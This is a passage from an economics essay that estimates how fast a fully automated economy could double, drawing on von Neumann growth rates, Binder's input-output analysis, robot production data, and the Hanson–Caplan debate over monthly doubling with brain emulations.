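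Over longer periods, demand depends on what the owners want. An investment is worth making only if it eventually pays for something that somebody values. Thompson and colleagues say that Restrepo's model leaves out satiation, the point where people want no more of a good. If owners reached that point for all goods and had no other use for wealth, they would stop investing and growth would end. This is the case where η rises without limit in the Euler equation.

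Owners may still want more capital for political power, military strength or status, and there is no obvious point at which they would have enough of these. The copies might also be customers if they owned property. In the talk *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek says more generally that an economy does not need human buyers and could run "of the machines, by the machines, and for the machines."

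## How fast an automated economy could reproduce itself

In an economy that can build its own workers, long-run growth equals the saving rate times output per unit of capital, minus depreciation. The theory takes output per unit of capital as given. For the baseline economy, the figure came from the capital-output ratio of a whole country, which counts houses and shops along with steel mills. An economy expanding as fast as possible would need steel mills far more than shops, so a realistic figure has to come from data on individual industries.

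The self-reproduction rate is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. Economists also call it the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to calculate it.

### A two-good example

In a paper that appeared in English in 1945, von Neumann described an economy as a set of processes that turn some goods into others. He assumed that the supply of labor could expand without limit, and he treated what workers consumed as another input. These assumptions suit workers that factories can build, though they described people in 1945 poorly.

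Suppose an economy makes only machines and buildings, and the machines do all the work. Producing one machine a year takes one machine and half a building. Producing one building a year takes half a machine and half a building. We assume for now that nothing wears out.

To produce 100 machines and 100 buildings a year, the economy needs 150 machines and 100 buildings. Its stock of machines then grows at 67 percent a year and its stock of buildings at 100 percent. The extra buildings are useless without machines to put in them, so the economy should make fewer buildings and more machines. If it makes 62 buildings for every 100 machines, it needs 131 machines and 81 buildings, and both stocks grow at about 76 percent a year. With any other mix, one of the stocks grows more slowly.

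To find this rate directly, let m and b be the yearly output of machines and buildings, and g the growth rate. All output goes into new capital, so

m = g × (m + 0.5b)

b = g × (0.5m + 0.5b)

Eliminating m and b leaves g² − 6g + 4 = 0, whose solutions are 0.76 and 5.24. The larger solution would require negative output of one of the goods, so the maximum growth rate is 0.76 a year, at which the economy doubles every 11 months.

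Real production also uses up materials and wears out equipment. The general condition, which has to hold for every good, is

yearly output = materials used up + replacement of worn-out capital + g × capital in use

If making each good used up a tenth of its own output and 5 percent of all capital wore out each year, growth in the example would fall to 0.9 × 0.76 − 0.05, or 0.64 a year. A computer can solve the same equations for hundreds of goods. A theorem in linear algebra guarantees that, for any number of goods, one solution has a positive output of every good, and that solution's growth rate is the maximum.

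### Input-output tables

The numbers for this calculation come from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s. In 1945, according to Binder, Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how quickly industry could mobilize for a war with the Soviet Union. The Census Bureau now surveys American businesses every five years, and the most recent full tables cover 2017.

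*The AI Industrial Explosion* combines these tables with official data on capital. For 398 kinds of goods and services, Binder calculates how many cents' worth of each goes into a dollar's worth of every other. The capital data list the equipment and structures each industry owns, in about 60 types such as trucks, metalworking machines and warehouses. He matches each type to the industry that makes it. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20 percent of its value a year, and structures 2 to 4 percent. Binder also adds roads, water systems and public power plants, because private industry depends on them, which raises the capital stock from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

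He then replaces the workers with machines. A robot body costs $30,000 and works around the clock, so it does the work of about four full-time employees. Every replacement, manual or office, also needs computing. An eight-chip server, with its share of the data center, costs $425,000 and provides enough for about 130 workers. With average pay of $70,000 a year, these figures imply a copying cost, c, of about 0.15 for a manual worker and 0.05 for an office worker. The computing part relies on Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power, which has a plausible range spanning a factor of 10,000.

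Robots and data centers have no long production history, so Binder approximates what it takes to make them. He assumes the robot industry buys the same inputs as a blend of four existing industries: 40 percent machinery, 30 percent electronics, 20 percent motor vehicles and 10 percent electrical equipment. He also assumes its factories resemble car plants.

In the fastest-growing economy, machinery rises from 1.1 to 17 percent of output, construction from 4.7 to almost 20 percent, and primary metals from 0.6 to 6.7 percent. Robots make up only 1.4 percent of output and data centers 0.5 percent.

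Binder's rates are higher than the baseline economy's partly because his economy invests almost nothing in houses, shops or restaurants. With free copies and fixed proportions of workers to equipment (σ = 0), the baseline economy could grow by at most 28 percent a year. Binder's comparable figure, with free labor, fixed methods and plants running their present hours, is 61 percent.

### The central results

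The table gives Binder's growth rates for four levels of plant use, as continuous rates per year, with doubling times in parentheses.

| How plants run | Free labor | Central cost of robots and computing | Ten times that cost | Central cost, with costlier mining and building delays | The same, after consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As at present | 0.61 (14 months) | 0.56 (15 months) | 0.33 (25 months) | 0.45 (18 months) | 0.23 (36 months) |
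| At full capacity within existing shifts | 0.77 (11 months) | 0.72 (12 months) | 0.42 (20 months) | 0.55 (15 months) | 0.30 (28 months) |
| Around the clock, with normal downtime | 0.85 (10 months) | 0.79 (11 months) | 0.46 (18 months) | 0.59 (14 months) | 0.32 (26 months) |
| Every hour of the week | 1.38 (6 months) | 1.26 (7 months) | 0.69 (12 months) | 0.95 (9 months) | 0.57 (15 months) |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two rows. Robots can change tools and make repairs faster than human crews, but furnaces still have to cool and cutting tools still wear out. That puts the doubling time at 9 to 14 months, before accounting for consumption.

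At the central estimate, the cost of robots and computing lowers growth by less than a tenth, because machine workers are a small part of what the economy has to build. Even at ten times that cost, which raises c to about 1.5 for a manual worker, the economy doubles in 12 to 25 months.

The hours that plants run matter more. An economy that got twice as much output from every machine and building would need half as much capital per unit of output, but the same amount of steel and electricity. Binder assumes that equipment wears out at the same yearly rate however hard it works. If wear instead rose in proportion to output, growth would be about 2.5 percentage points lower with plants running around the clock, and 9 points lower with no downtime at all.

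Building delays slow growth because materials in an unfinished factory produce nothing, and the loss from waiting is larger when the economy grows faster. The table assumes an average delay of one month for equipment and six months for structures. Builders add materials gradually, so a six-month average delay corresponds to about a year of construction. Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. If structures had an average delay of two years, growth in the around-the-clock case would fall from 0.79 to about 0.48, even without costlier mining.

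The last column uses the Euler equation to allow for consumption. With an η of 1.5 and an impatience of 10 percent a year, the economy reinvests a little over half of its net output and doubles in 15 to 26 months. Writing for a general audience, Binder gives a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output, and points out that the flow of goods to consumers would double just as fast.

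Rivalry between countries could push investment higher, because the one that reinvested more would soon outproduce the other.

### Ores and fuel

Mining gets harder as the best deposits run out. *The AI Industrial Explosion* models this by raising the capital that mines and wells need per unit of output. Over the first several doublings, Binder expects copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines to need two to three times as much capital, and iron mines about one and a half times as much. Together these increases for metals lower growth by only about 0.02 a year, and manufacturers could avoid some of the loss by switching materials, for example from copper to aluminum in wiring.

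Fuel is a much bigger problem, because building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil reserves. If oil and gas wells needed five times as much capital, growth in the around-the-clock case would fall from 0.79 to 0.58 a year. If the economy ran entirely on electricity, it would grow at 0.50 a year with nuclear power or 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, at the costs expected in 2030. The solar figure is probably too high, since four hours of storage would not last a night.

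The range of 9 to 14 months does not fully reflect these losses. In calculating it, Binder doubles the capital needs of mines and wells to account for both poorer ores and the replacement of fossil fuels. That lowers growth only to 0.70, whereas his direct calculations for solar and nuclear power give 0.45 to 0.50 before any building delays. An economy that gave up fossil fuels but kept today's methods would therefore take longer to double, and Binder puts the time closer to two years than one.

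*The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates how long each industry's capital would take to produce enough to replace itself, including everything its suppliers need. This takes 10 days for computing and 29 days for machine tools, but about 1.6 years for solar power. An economy that depends on a given power source can't grow faster than that source can reproduce itself.

### Other countries and other recipes

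The United States could be unusual, so *The AI Industrial Explosion* repeats the free-labor calculation for 17 other rich countries, using coarser tables with 45 industries. The results for Ireland and Britain are unreliable, because Ireland's output includes profits that multinational companies book there without having factories, and the British capital data appear to be faulty. Among the remaining countries, growth rates range from 0.39 a year in Germany, which doubles the economy in 1.8 years, to 0.68 in France, which doubles it in about one year. The average is 0.54, the same as the American figure from the coarser tables.

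This agreement makes it less likely that the result comes from a quirk of American statistics. But the countries have similar industries and measure capital in similar ways, so they may share errors that comparing them would do little to reveal. China, the most important manufacturing country, is missing because Binder found no reliable data for it.

The calculations so far assume the production methods of 2017, which suit expensive human workers and low interest rates. Binder therefore recalculated the growth rate with methods that suit machine workers. He gave each industry its own building delays, shortened on the assumption that automated crews match today's fastest builders. This gave a starting rate of 0.68 a year. Removing things that exist only for human employees, such as offices, payroll departments and drivers' cabs, raises the rate to 0.88. Better management, shorter-lived equipment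 and more labor-intensive production then raise it to 1.28, as described earlier.

Shorter-lived equipment helps because a fast-growing economy gets little benefit from durability. If the economy doubles every year, it will be a billion times larger by the time a new 30-year machine wears out, so the machine's output in its last decade will be negligible by comparison. A cheaper machine that lasts five years would leave more capital for immediate expansion.

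Old American production methods provide separate evidence. Since 1947, firms have replaced workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also required more capital per unit of output, so the growth rate that American methods could support if labor were free has more than halved. If labor became cheap again, a steel mill with fifty workers and little machinery could be a better investment than one with five workers and a lot of machinery.

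Binder found 97 goods that he could compare across at least some of the tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017, and used a computer program to choose the cheapest method for each. The economy grows at 1.12 a year if he counts only goods measured in physical units, such as tons of aluminum, and leaves out what exists for human employees. Growth rises to between 1.69 and 1.84 if he includes all 97 goods, better management and shorter-lived equipment.

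Binder's central estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. The upper end is weakly supported because he used the AI model Claude to estimate how much cheaper each kind of equipment could become if it did not have to last, and no measurements back those estimates. The range leaves out consumption and the rising cost of fuel, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier figure of 9 to 14 months.

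### Getting from today's economy to the fastest-growing one

Today's economy has the wrong mix of industries for such growth, and changing it takes time. Binder finds that if every job in American industry were automated, electricity output would take about four years to double and about two more to double again. These times are for a case in which half of output is reinvested, the average building delay is six months, and consumption never falls below its present level. Machinery and metals double within months because they start so small, whereas power generation is already large and needs a lot of capital to expand. Converting existing buildings and equipment would save a few months at most, since people still use most of them and houses are poorly suited to factory work.

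### Other estimates

Forethought researchers Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar also estimated in 2025 that a fully automated economy could double in about a year. *The AI Industrial Explosion* cites their estimate and Hanson's 2001 paper as agreeing with its own result. The agreement with Hanson is mostly a coincidence, because his 18-month doubling time came from falling computer prices, while Binder holds technology constant.

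Evidence about robots comes from Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI. It estimates production in 2025 and the recent trend for five kinds of robot:

| Kind of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
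| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The humanoid trend is a poor guide to mass production because it starts from a very small base and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. To estimate how fast production could grow under strong demand, Denain and Rivière looked at earlier emergencies. American fighter plane production grew by 25 percent a year before the country mobilized for the Second World War, and nearly tripled each year afterward. Soviet tank production went from growing by about a third a year to nearly doubling each year. They conclude that a comparable shock today could make the established kinds of robot double every 10 to 16 months.

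Factories and parts would limit the initial pace. A new robot plant takes 6 to 9 months to build in China if funding is unlimited, and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. If every suitable reducer made today went into humanoid robots, manufacturers could build about 500,000 a year. Denain and Rivière expect that reducer output could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand surged. If the surge came at the end of 2027, they consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible.

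These doubling times look similar to Binder's, but they are for a single industry. An industry can double every year by taking steel, electricity and workers from the rest of the economy, as aircraft makers did in wartime, but the whole economy has no outside source of them. Denain and Rivière also assume that people run the factories, and they leave out robots that help build other robots. Their figures are therefore most useful as a check on the early years of the transition, when Binder's model also needs tens of millions of robots.

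### Average recipes and dollar figures

Binder's calculation assumes that each new plant will need the same inputs as the average existing plant. New plants may need less, since the top tenth of American factories get roughly 50 percent more output than average from the same inputs. They may need more if the best sites are taken. The larger uncertainty is that the calculation goes far beyond existing experience. Leontief's projection for steel covered five years of fairly ordinary change, while Binder's calculation increases machinery's share of output sixteenfold.

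The tables record dollars instead of tons and kilowatt-hours, but the choice of units doesn't by itself change the growth rate. Suppose a machine in the two-good economy sells for $1 million and a building for $3 million. Writing the requirements in dollars changes two of the four numbers, but the growth rate is still 0.76. The units cancel out because each good is both an input and an output.

Dollar figures are misleading when one category contains different products. A dollar spent on electronics might buy part of a telephone or part of a machine tool, and only the machine tool helps the economy expand. The capital data are even coarser. They cover only about 70 groups of industries, and Binder gives every industry in a group the same capital per dollar of sales. Chip plants are among the most expensive factories in the world, but Binder therefore gives them only as much capital per dollar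 of sales as thermostat makers.

Coarser data can make growth look slower. Grouping the American economy into 45 industries instead of 398 lowers its estimated growth rate by about 11 percent. But averages can hide a single product whose output is slow to expand, most likely chips.

### Could chips hold everything up?

*Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, by an engineer who develops AI for a Samsung chip plant, estimates that production of the most advanced chips would grow by 17 to 18 percent a year with capable humanoid robots and AI that could do all office work, compared with 14 percent without them. A leading-edge plant takes two to four years to build, and engineers then have to learn how to make chips there with few defects. Each wafer, the silicon disc from which manufacturers cut chips, goes through thousands of steps over several months. A small change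 in one step can cause a fault hundreds of steps later, so engineers have to keep running real wafers to find out what works, and faster thinking does not shorten the wait for results.

The engineer calls the growth figure a guess and applies it only to the next two or three years. The argument is persuasive over that period, and Binder's assumptions about chips look optimistic by comparison. His recalculation starts with 90 days to process an advanced wafer but assumes automation can cut this to 30.

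A long delay does less damage in an economy that has been growing steadily and can plan for it. If growth is 0.6 a year and capital takes three years to start working, the economy has grown about sixfold by then, so the delay has roughly the same effect as a sixfold increase in cost. Binder tested a larger increase, with robots and computing ten times as expensive, and growth in the around-the-clock case still reached 0.46 a year.

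This reasoning holds only if chip makers can build many plants at once and their specialized equipment suppliers can expand with them. If so, investment can still multiply chips, even though they are expensive and slow to arrive. If some link in the supply chain is hard to duplicate, advanced chips behave like a fixed factor, and the number of copied workers can grow only as fast as that link does. Copying experienced engineers would help where expertise is scarce, but not where a process takes a fixed amount of time. *The AI Industrial Explosion* later acknowledges that chips and robots could be more of a constraint than energy or raw materials, because their supply chains are longer and harder to analyze from first principles.

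### Why physical output is not GDP

Binder measures growth in physical output and does not convert it into gross domestic product (GDP). GDP adds up different goods by their prices, which mass production by machines would change radically. He argues that the quantity of things built is also a better guide than GDP to military power and material abundance.

A simple case shows how far the two measures can diverge. Suppose factory goods make up 10 percent of GDP and human services the other 90 percent. Factory output doubles every year for five years, while services stay the same. At the original prices, GDP rises about fourfold:

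0.1 × 32 + 0.9 = 4.1

But factory goods would become much cheaper. If their prices fell so far that people still spent only 10 percent of their income on them, GDP measured with continuously updated prices would rise by just 41 percent (32^0.1 = 1.41), although the number of factories, trucks and robots would be the same under either measure.

New products make comparisons over long periods even harder. "Real GDP is not a quantity," Trammell said in a 2025 interview with Epoch AI. He imagined an economy in which people can consume only horses, which they ride, milk and skin. Any ordinary index of consumption doubles when the number of horses doubles, so with enough horses the index can exceed any level. But there may be no number of horses that someone would value as much as living like a middle-class American today.

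Binder's economy makes more of what factories already made in 2017, so his doubling times describe industrial capacity better than they describe living standards.

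## What it would take to double output every month

Binder's central estimate is that an economy using existing production methods would double every four to eight months if it reinvested everything. Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of emulated workers, or "ems," that doubles every few weeks. He expects fast growth because competition would be stronger, computers would matter more and, above all, factories could make labor as fast as they make other capital.

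None of these reasons implies a particular growth rate. In a 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum, Hanson guessed that the ability to make workers on demand could "easily double or quadruple growth rates." Quadrupling today's rate would double output about every four years. In his book, Hanson chooses a much shorter doubling time of one month, based on two other estimates, one of how fast machines can copy themselves and one based on past jumps in growth. The economist Bryan Caplan quotes both estimates in his June 2016 review on Econlib.

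### Machines that copy themselves

Hanson starts with a 3D printer that can print about half of its own components in three days. If the other half took equally long to make, the printer could copy itself in about a week. If that half took ten times as long, the printer would need five weeks. He concludes that present manufacturing could reproduce itself in a few weeks to a few months.

The printer is a poor stand-in for an economy, because it depends on plastic, motors, chips and electricity that other industries supply. William Bradley, a NASA consultant, found a similar dependence in 1980 when he investigated whether a machine shop could copy itself (reprinted in Freitas and Merkle, 2004, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*). He concluded that skilled operators could make every machine in the shop with the shop's own tools. But the shop would still need steel, power and abrasives from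 outside, and robots replacing the operators would need computer chips.

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* shows how much these outside supplies matter. Machine tools could replace their own capital in 29 days, close to Hanson's figure for the printer. The economy as a whole would still take at least seven months to double, because its mines, power stations, steel mills and construction firms would all have to expand at the same time.

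### Past jumps in growth

Hanson's other estimate comes from a statistical model he first published in 1998, in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*. He fits curves to 54 estimates of world output over the last two million years, treating history as a few long eras, each with its own steady growth rate. He uses the data to estimate how abruptly one era gives way to the next. His preferred version has three economic eras and an average error of 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single accelerating curve.

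| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the era before |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of animal brains | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140-fold |
| Next era, if the pattern continues | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | 140- to 250-fold |

The close fit is weak evidence about the next era because the forecast rests on just three speed-ups. One of them comes from comparing the size of animals' brains with the size of the human economy. The growth rate for hunting depends largely on two population estimates, one for about two million years ago and one for 750,000 BC. Output before modern times is inferred from population, assuming that consumption per person stayed roughly the same.

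The forecast also changes with the form of the model. Hanson tried a simpler version that adds up four growth curves, and its average error was 1.8 percent, almost as small as the more complex version's. The past speed-ups in the simpler version imply that the next doubling time could be about three weeks, five weeks, one year or four years.

The 6.3-year doubling time for industry is also a problem, because the world economy has never doubled that fast. In Hanson's model, the present is the middle of a slow transition, and the new era overtakes the old one in 2020. World output should have been growing by about 5.5 percent a year by then, but it grew by only 3 to 4 percent a year in the preceding decade.

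The IEEE Spectrum article uses the actual doubling time of 15 years and says that past transitions made growth 60 to 250 times as fast. It concludes that the economy would next double in a week to a month. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives a range of about three weeks to three months, so the published range fits the 6.3-year figure better.

Hanson also tested the model by fitting it to data up to 1900 and forecasting the next century, when world output grew 37-fold. The simpler version predicted 35-fold growth. The preferred version predicted 22-fold growth, mainly because it dated the industrial transition too late. Predictions of when an era will end have been no more accurate. If the industrial era had brought as many doublings as hunting or farming, the next era would have begun in 1976 or 1996.

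Hanson is more cautious about this evidence than his choice of one month suggests. In the book he calls it "only a weak clue," and in another version of his 1998 abstract he writes that the record "weakly suggests" a new era of very fast growth. Past eras show that growth rates can jump by a large factor, but not whether the new doubling time would be a month or a year.

### Six weeks of output

Doubling every month means growing at a continuous rate of 12 × 0.693, or 8.3 a year. With the growth formula from the AK model,

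saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation = 8.3

For output to double every month, each dollar of capital must produce about $8.30 of output a year, even if people reinvest everything and little wears out. The economy's capital stock can be worth only 44 days of output, so a factory that cost $44 million would have to add $1 million of value every day. In the baseline economy, the capital stock is worth three years of output, so capital would have to become about 25 times as productive.

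Capital must be more productive if its owners consume part of their income than if they reinvest all of it. With the patience and preferences assumed in Epoch AI's *GATE* model, owners would save about two thirds of output, and only if capital earned about 1,250 percent a year. The capital stock could then be worth no more than four weeks of output.

These figures assume that new capital starts work as soon as someone pays for it.

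### What delays cost

Suppose that output becomes working capital only after a delay of T years. The capital that starts work today then comes from output produced T years ago, when the economy was smaller by a factor of e^(gT). If B is output per unit of capital and the economy reinvests everything, its growth rate satisfies

g = B × e^(−gT)

so the required productivity of capital is

B = g × e^(gT)

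In an economy that doubles monthly, the last term doubles with each month of delay.

| Delay before new capital works | Required output per unit of capital, compared with no delay | Capital stock may be worth at most |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 44 days of output |
| 1 month | 2 times | 22 days |
| 3 months | 8 times | 5.5 days |
| 6 months | 64 times | 16 hours |
| 12 months | 4,096 times | 15 minutes |

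T is the average delay across all of a project's inputs. Even if builders matched Tesla's 168 days in Shanghai, the average delay would be about 84 days, and the required productivity would be almost seven times as high as with no delay. Three weeks at sea also raise the requirement by about 60 percent for the goods shipped, which supports Hanson's expectation that fast growth would favor local production.

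Better machines only partly make up for long delays. With a six-month delay, an economy whose capital produces its own value in a year grows at a rate of 0.70 per year and doubles every 12 months. Making its capital a hundred times as productive raises the growth rate only eightfold, to 5.7, so output doubles every six weeks. Monthly doubling therefore requires both very productive capital and average delays of weeks.

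### Cheaper copies

Making copies cheaper raises output per unit of capital, but monthly doubling requires an extremely low price even with the Cobb-Douglas function, which assumes that labor can replace capital fairly easily. The baseline economy could double monthly only if the copying cost, c, were about 0.014, or five days' pay, which is about $800 for a worker who earns $60,000 a year. Each worker would also have less than a six-hundredth of the equipment that workers use today. If substitution is harder, even free copies may not be enough. They would allow monthly doubling only if σ were about 0.75 or more, which is above the ranges estimated by Chirinko and by Oberfield and Raval.

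How close an emulation comes to this price depends mostly on how much of the brain's detail it has to reproduce. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing needs for different levels of detail in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008). A model that tracks when each neuron fires needs about 10^18 operations a second. Modeling the electrical behavior of each part of a neuron takes about 10^22, and adding the cell's chemistry takes about 10^25. Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 is only for matching the brain's abilities.

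Erdil and Besiroglu's price of $15,000 for 10^15 operations a second dates from 2023. Chips have since become roughly twice as cost-effective, but a working server costs more than its chips, so $10,000 is a reasonable round figure for 2026. An emulation running around the clock supplies about four worker-years of labor a year, so the cost per worker is a quarter of the hardware price.

The last two columns of the table assume that computing prices keep halving every 1.7 years, as in Epoch AI's recent data. A c of 2.7 is the limit for lasting growth at a saving rate of 20 percent.

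| What the computer reproduces | Operations per second | Hardware for one emulation | c | Years until c is 2.7 | Years until c is 0.014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The brain's abilities only | 10^15 | $10,000 | 0.04 | 0 | 3 |
| Firing of each neuron | 10^18 | $10 million | 42 | 7 | 20 |
| Electrical activity within neurons | 10^22 | $100 billion | 420,000 | 29 | 42 |
| Cell chemistry as well | 10^25 | $100 trillion | 420 million | 46 | 59 |

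At today's prices, copying would produce no growth at any level of detail that Sandberg and Bostrom considered. With a 20 percent saving rate, it produces growth only if the hardware to run one emulation continuously costs less than about $640,000. Saving 40 percent raises that limit to about $1.8 million, and reinvesting everything raises it to about $7 million, but hardware for the simplest of these models costs $10 million. Doubling output every month would require a price of about $3,300, including the emulation's share of buildings and power equipment, and a $30,000 robot body alone would exceed that.

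Electricity is a separate obstacle. If today's chips use about half a kilowatt per 10^15 operations a second, an emulation that needs 10^18 operations a second draws 500 kilowatts. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for one worker-year would cost about $88,000, more than the worker's wage, even if the hardware were free.

Specialized chips could run a brain model far more efficiently than the general-purpose chips priced here, and researchers may find that they can leave out most of the detail. Sandberg and Bostrom's levels of detail differ by factors of a thousand or more in the computing power they need, so uncertainty about neuroscience is much larger than uncertainty about chip prices. AI that can do the same work without copying a brain avoids most of this cost.

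### Faster minds

Emulations think faster on faster computers, but Hanson calls it a myth that economic growth would speed up in proportion. He expects the cost of running an emulation to be roughly proportional to its speed, up to about a million times human speed. One emulation at a thousand times human speed would therefore cost about as much as a thousand at human speed and do about as much work, so the growth equations can treat it as additional labor.

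Extra labor alone cannot double output every month. Even if robots and computing were free, Binder's growth rate would rise only from 1.26 to 1.38 a year, because the rest of the capital would still take as long to produce.

Speed does help with work that people cannot divide among a large team. A design that takes one engineer a year of thought would take an emulation at a thousand times human speed about nine hours. *Variations*, a chapter of Hanson's book, puts the typical speed of emulations within a factor of four of that level. But a casting would still take three hours to cool, which would feel like four months to the emulation. An economy that grows by building more of its existing factories also has little design work to wait for. Speed would help most in developing better factories, which would speed up growth by improving technology.

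### Smaller and shorter-lived equipment

Smaller machines could make more direct use of fast minds. If a robot arm is scaled down to a fifth of its length and its hand still moves at the same speed, each movement takes a fifth of the time. The arm and the parts it handles both have 1/125 of their original mass, so each kilogram of machinery processes five times as much material per hour. Fast minds could control these quicker movements. Hanson calculates that an emulation running at a thousand times human speed would find a body about a millimeter tall natural to operate.

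Living things follow a similar but weaker rule. Freitas and Merkle compared 126 species and nine actual or proposed self-copying machines, and found that reproduction time rises with the fourth root of mass. On their trend line, a one-kilogram organism or machine takes about seven months to reproduce, and a half-gram one takes about one month. Reproducing twelve times as fast would require about a 20,000th of the mass.

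The trend mostly describes organisms, which grow from raw food without a separate industry to supply their parts. Many industrial processes also gain nothing from small scale. A chemical reaction takes as long in a small tank as in a large one, and small machines need proportionally finer tolerances. If the economy needs full-sized power lines, furnaces and vehicles, it also needs equipment large enough to make them.

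Making equipment less durable is simpler, and it helps even more than in an economy that doubles yearly, because what a machine produces in its second year hardly matters. Hanson expects builders to use quickly assembled, modular structures and more single-use products. But worn-out equipment needs replacing, which limits the gain. If machines last six months on average, depreciation is 2 a year, and the required output per unit of capital rises from 8.3 to 10.3. Cutting durability that far is worthwhile only if it makes the equipment at least a fifth cheaper.

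### New technology

With present methods, solar power takes about 1.6 years to reproduce itself, which is far too slow for monthly doubling. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* examines how much an advanced design could shorten this time, starting from the energy needed to produce each material. Today's panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, and much of their mass helps them survive outdoors for 25 years. Binder instead designs panels, wiring and batteries for one year of service.

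A system of this kind with storage and 1,000 kilometers of transmission lines would take about ten days to generate the energy used to build it. The factories that make it also take energy to build, and in a fast-growing economy each has produced little by the time the next one has to be built. Once the energy and time needed to build these factories are included, the power supply could double every 16 days. The other designs that Binder considers would double it in 9 to 23 days. Even with up to 12 days of transport between production steps, doubling takes no more than about a month.

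The design depends on solar cells with two light-absorbing layers, one made of perovskite, which nobody yet produces on the necessary scale. But most of the design is made of ordinary materials, and the estimate does not depend on one exceptional component.

Fast solar power would speed up only the slowest part of the economy. If energy were free but other methods stayed the same, Binder's maximum growth rate would rise from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year. The rest of industry would still have to reproduce itself five or six times as fast to reach 8.3. Binder thinks mining and smelting probably could, but is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips.

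Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* guesses that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years. If all the remaining industries improved at that pace, and every gain made them reproduce faster, they would need two and a half to ten years to reach monthly doubling. More research could shorten this. Delays would also have to fall to weeks, which better robots would not automatically achieve.

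More radical technology might double faster. The fastest algae and cyanobacteria double every couple of hours, so physics allows self-copying much faster than once a month. But algae cannot generate electricity or build large, stable structures. Machines that assemble products molecule by molecule might combine the speed of living cells with the abilities of industry, though nobody has built them.

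In 2008, Hanson thought such nanotechnology could not transform growth on its own, because it would lower only the cost of manufacturing capital, which he put at under 10 percent of American output. That argument applies to an economy where human labor is scarce. Once factories can make workers, the productivity of the remaining capital limits how fast the economy can grow, so improving it matters much more.

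Even if the economy reached monthly doubling, it could not keep up that pace for long on Earth without using energy more efficiently. People now use energy at a rate of about 18 terawatts. Binder calculates that covering all land with his solar power system would supply about 6,000 terawatts. Energy use would reach that level after a little over eight doublings, or less than nine months. Hanson expects the era of emulations to last a year or two, or 12 to 24 doublings, so energy use per unit of output would have to fall at least twelvefold even for the shorter period.

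### Caplan's objection

Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, rejects the monthly figure. He wrote on Econlib that "the global economy will never double in size annually, much less monthly," whatever happens with AI. He argues that growth runs into hundreds of bottlenecks, such as zoning rules, other regulation, natural resources and suitable locations. If emulations were bad at any crucial task, the economy would also have to wait for humans to do it. He would be amazed if emulations even doubled today's growth rate.

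Caplan also argues that extraordinary predictions are almost always wrong and so need overwhelming evidence, and he finds Hanson's two estimates flimsy. In a 2016 follow-up on Econlib, he says there may be a 1 percent chance that emulations arrive within a century. If they do, he considers a one-in-a-million chance of monthly doubling generous. He accuses Hanson of applying standard growth theory to a situation it wasn't designed for.

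Hanson replies that the same argument would have ruled out the jumps from foraging to farming and from farming to industry. Obstacles delayed both, but people eventually overcame them. He expects regulation to delay the start of an emulation economy too, and his book is about what happens after that. A city or nation that removed its obstacles might quickly dominate the world, which would be a strong reason to remove them. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson writes that Caplan seems to accept that standard models predict far faster growth once factories can make substitutes for workers.

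Caplan answers that monthly doubling means overcoming an accelerating series of bottlenecks, since larger and faster changes meet more obstacles. The delay formula supports him on this point. If every new factory had to wait two years for a permit after its builders had committed the materials, capital would have to be four times as productive as it would be without the wait for output to double every year, and 17 million times as productive for output to double every month. An economy could therefore double every year despite considerable ordinary friction, but monthly doubling would be possible only if almost nothing held up construction.

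Caplan's case is much weaker against yearly doubling. He lists kinds of bottlenecks without estimating how much any of them would slow growth. Binder's industry data suggest that existing methods could come close to doubling physical output every year if machines did all the work and owners reinvested most of the proceeds. Rules could prevent this, but they would have to hold indefinitely in every country able to build such an economy.

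In a comment under Caplan's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly asked which part of the infrastructure could not double within a year, however advanced technology became. He argued that to rule this out, Caplan would have to know a reason molecular nanotechnology is impossible that Eric Drexler, the engineer best known for proposing it, does not. The question is a good challenge to "never," because a single workable technology would refute it. It supports Hanson's estimate much less, since a physically possible technology may still take a long time to develop, and copying workers does not automatically provide it.
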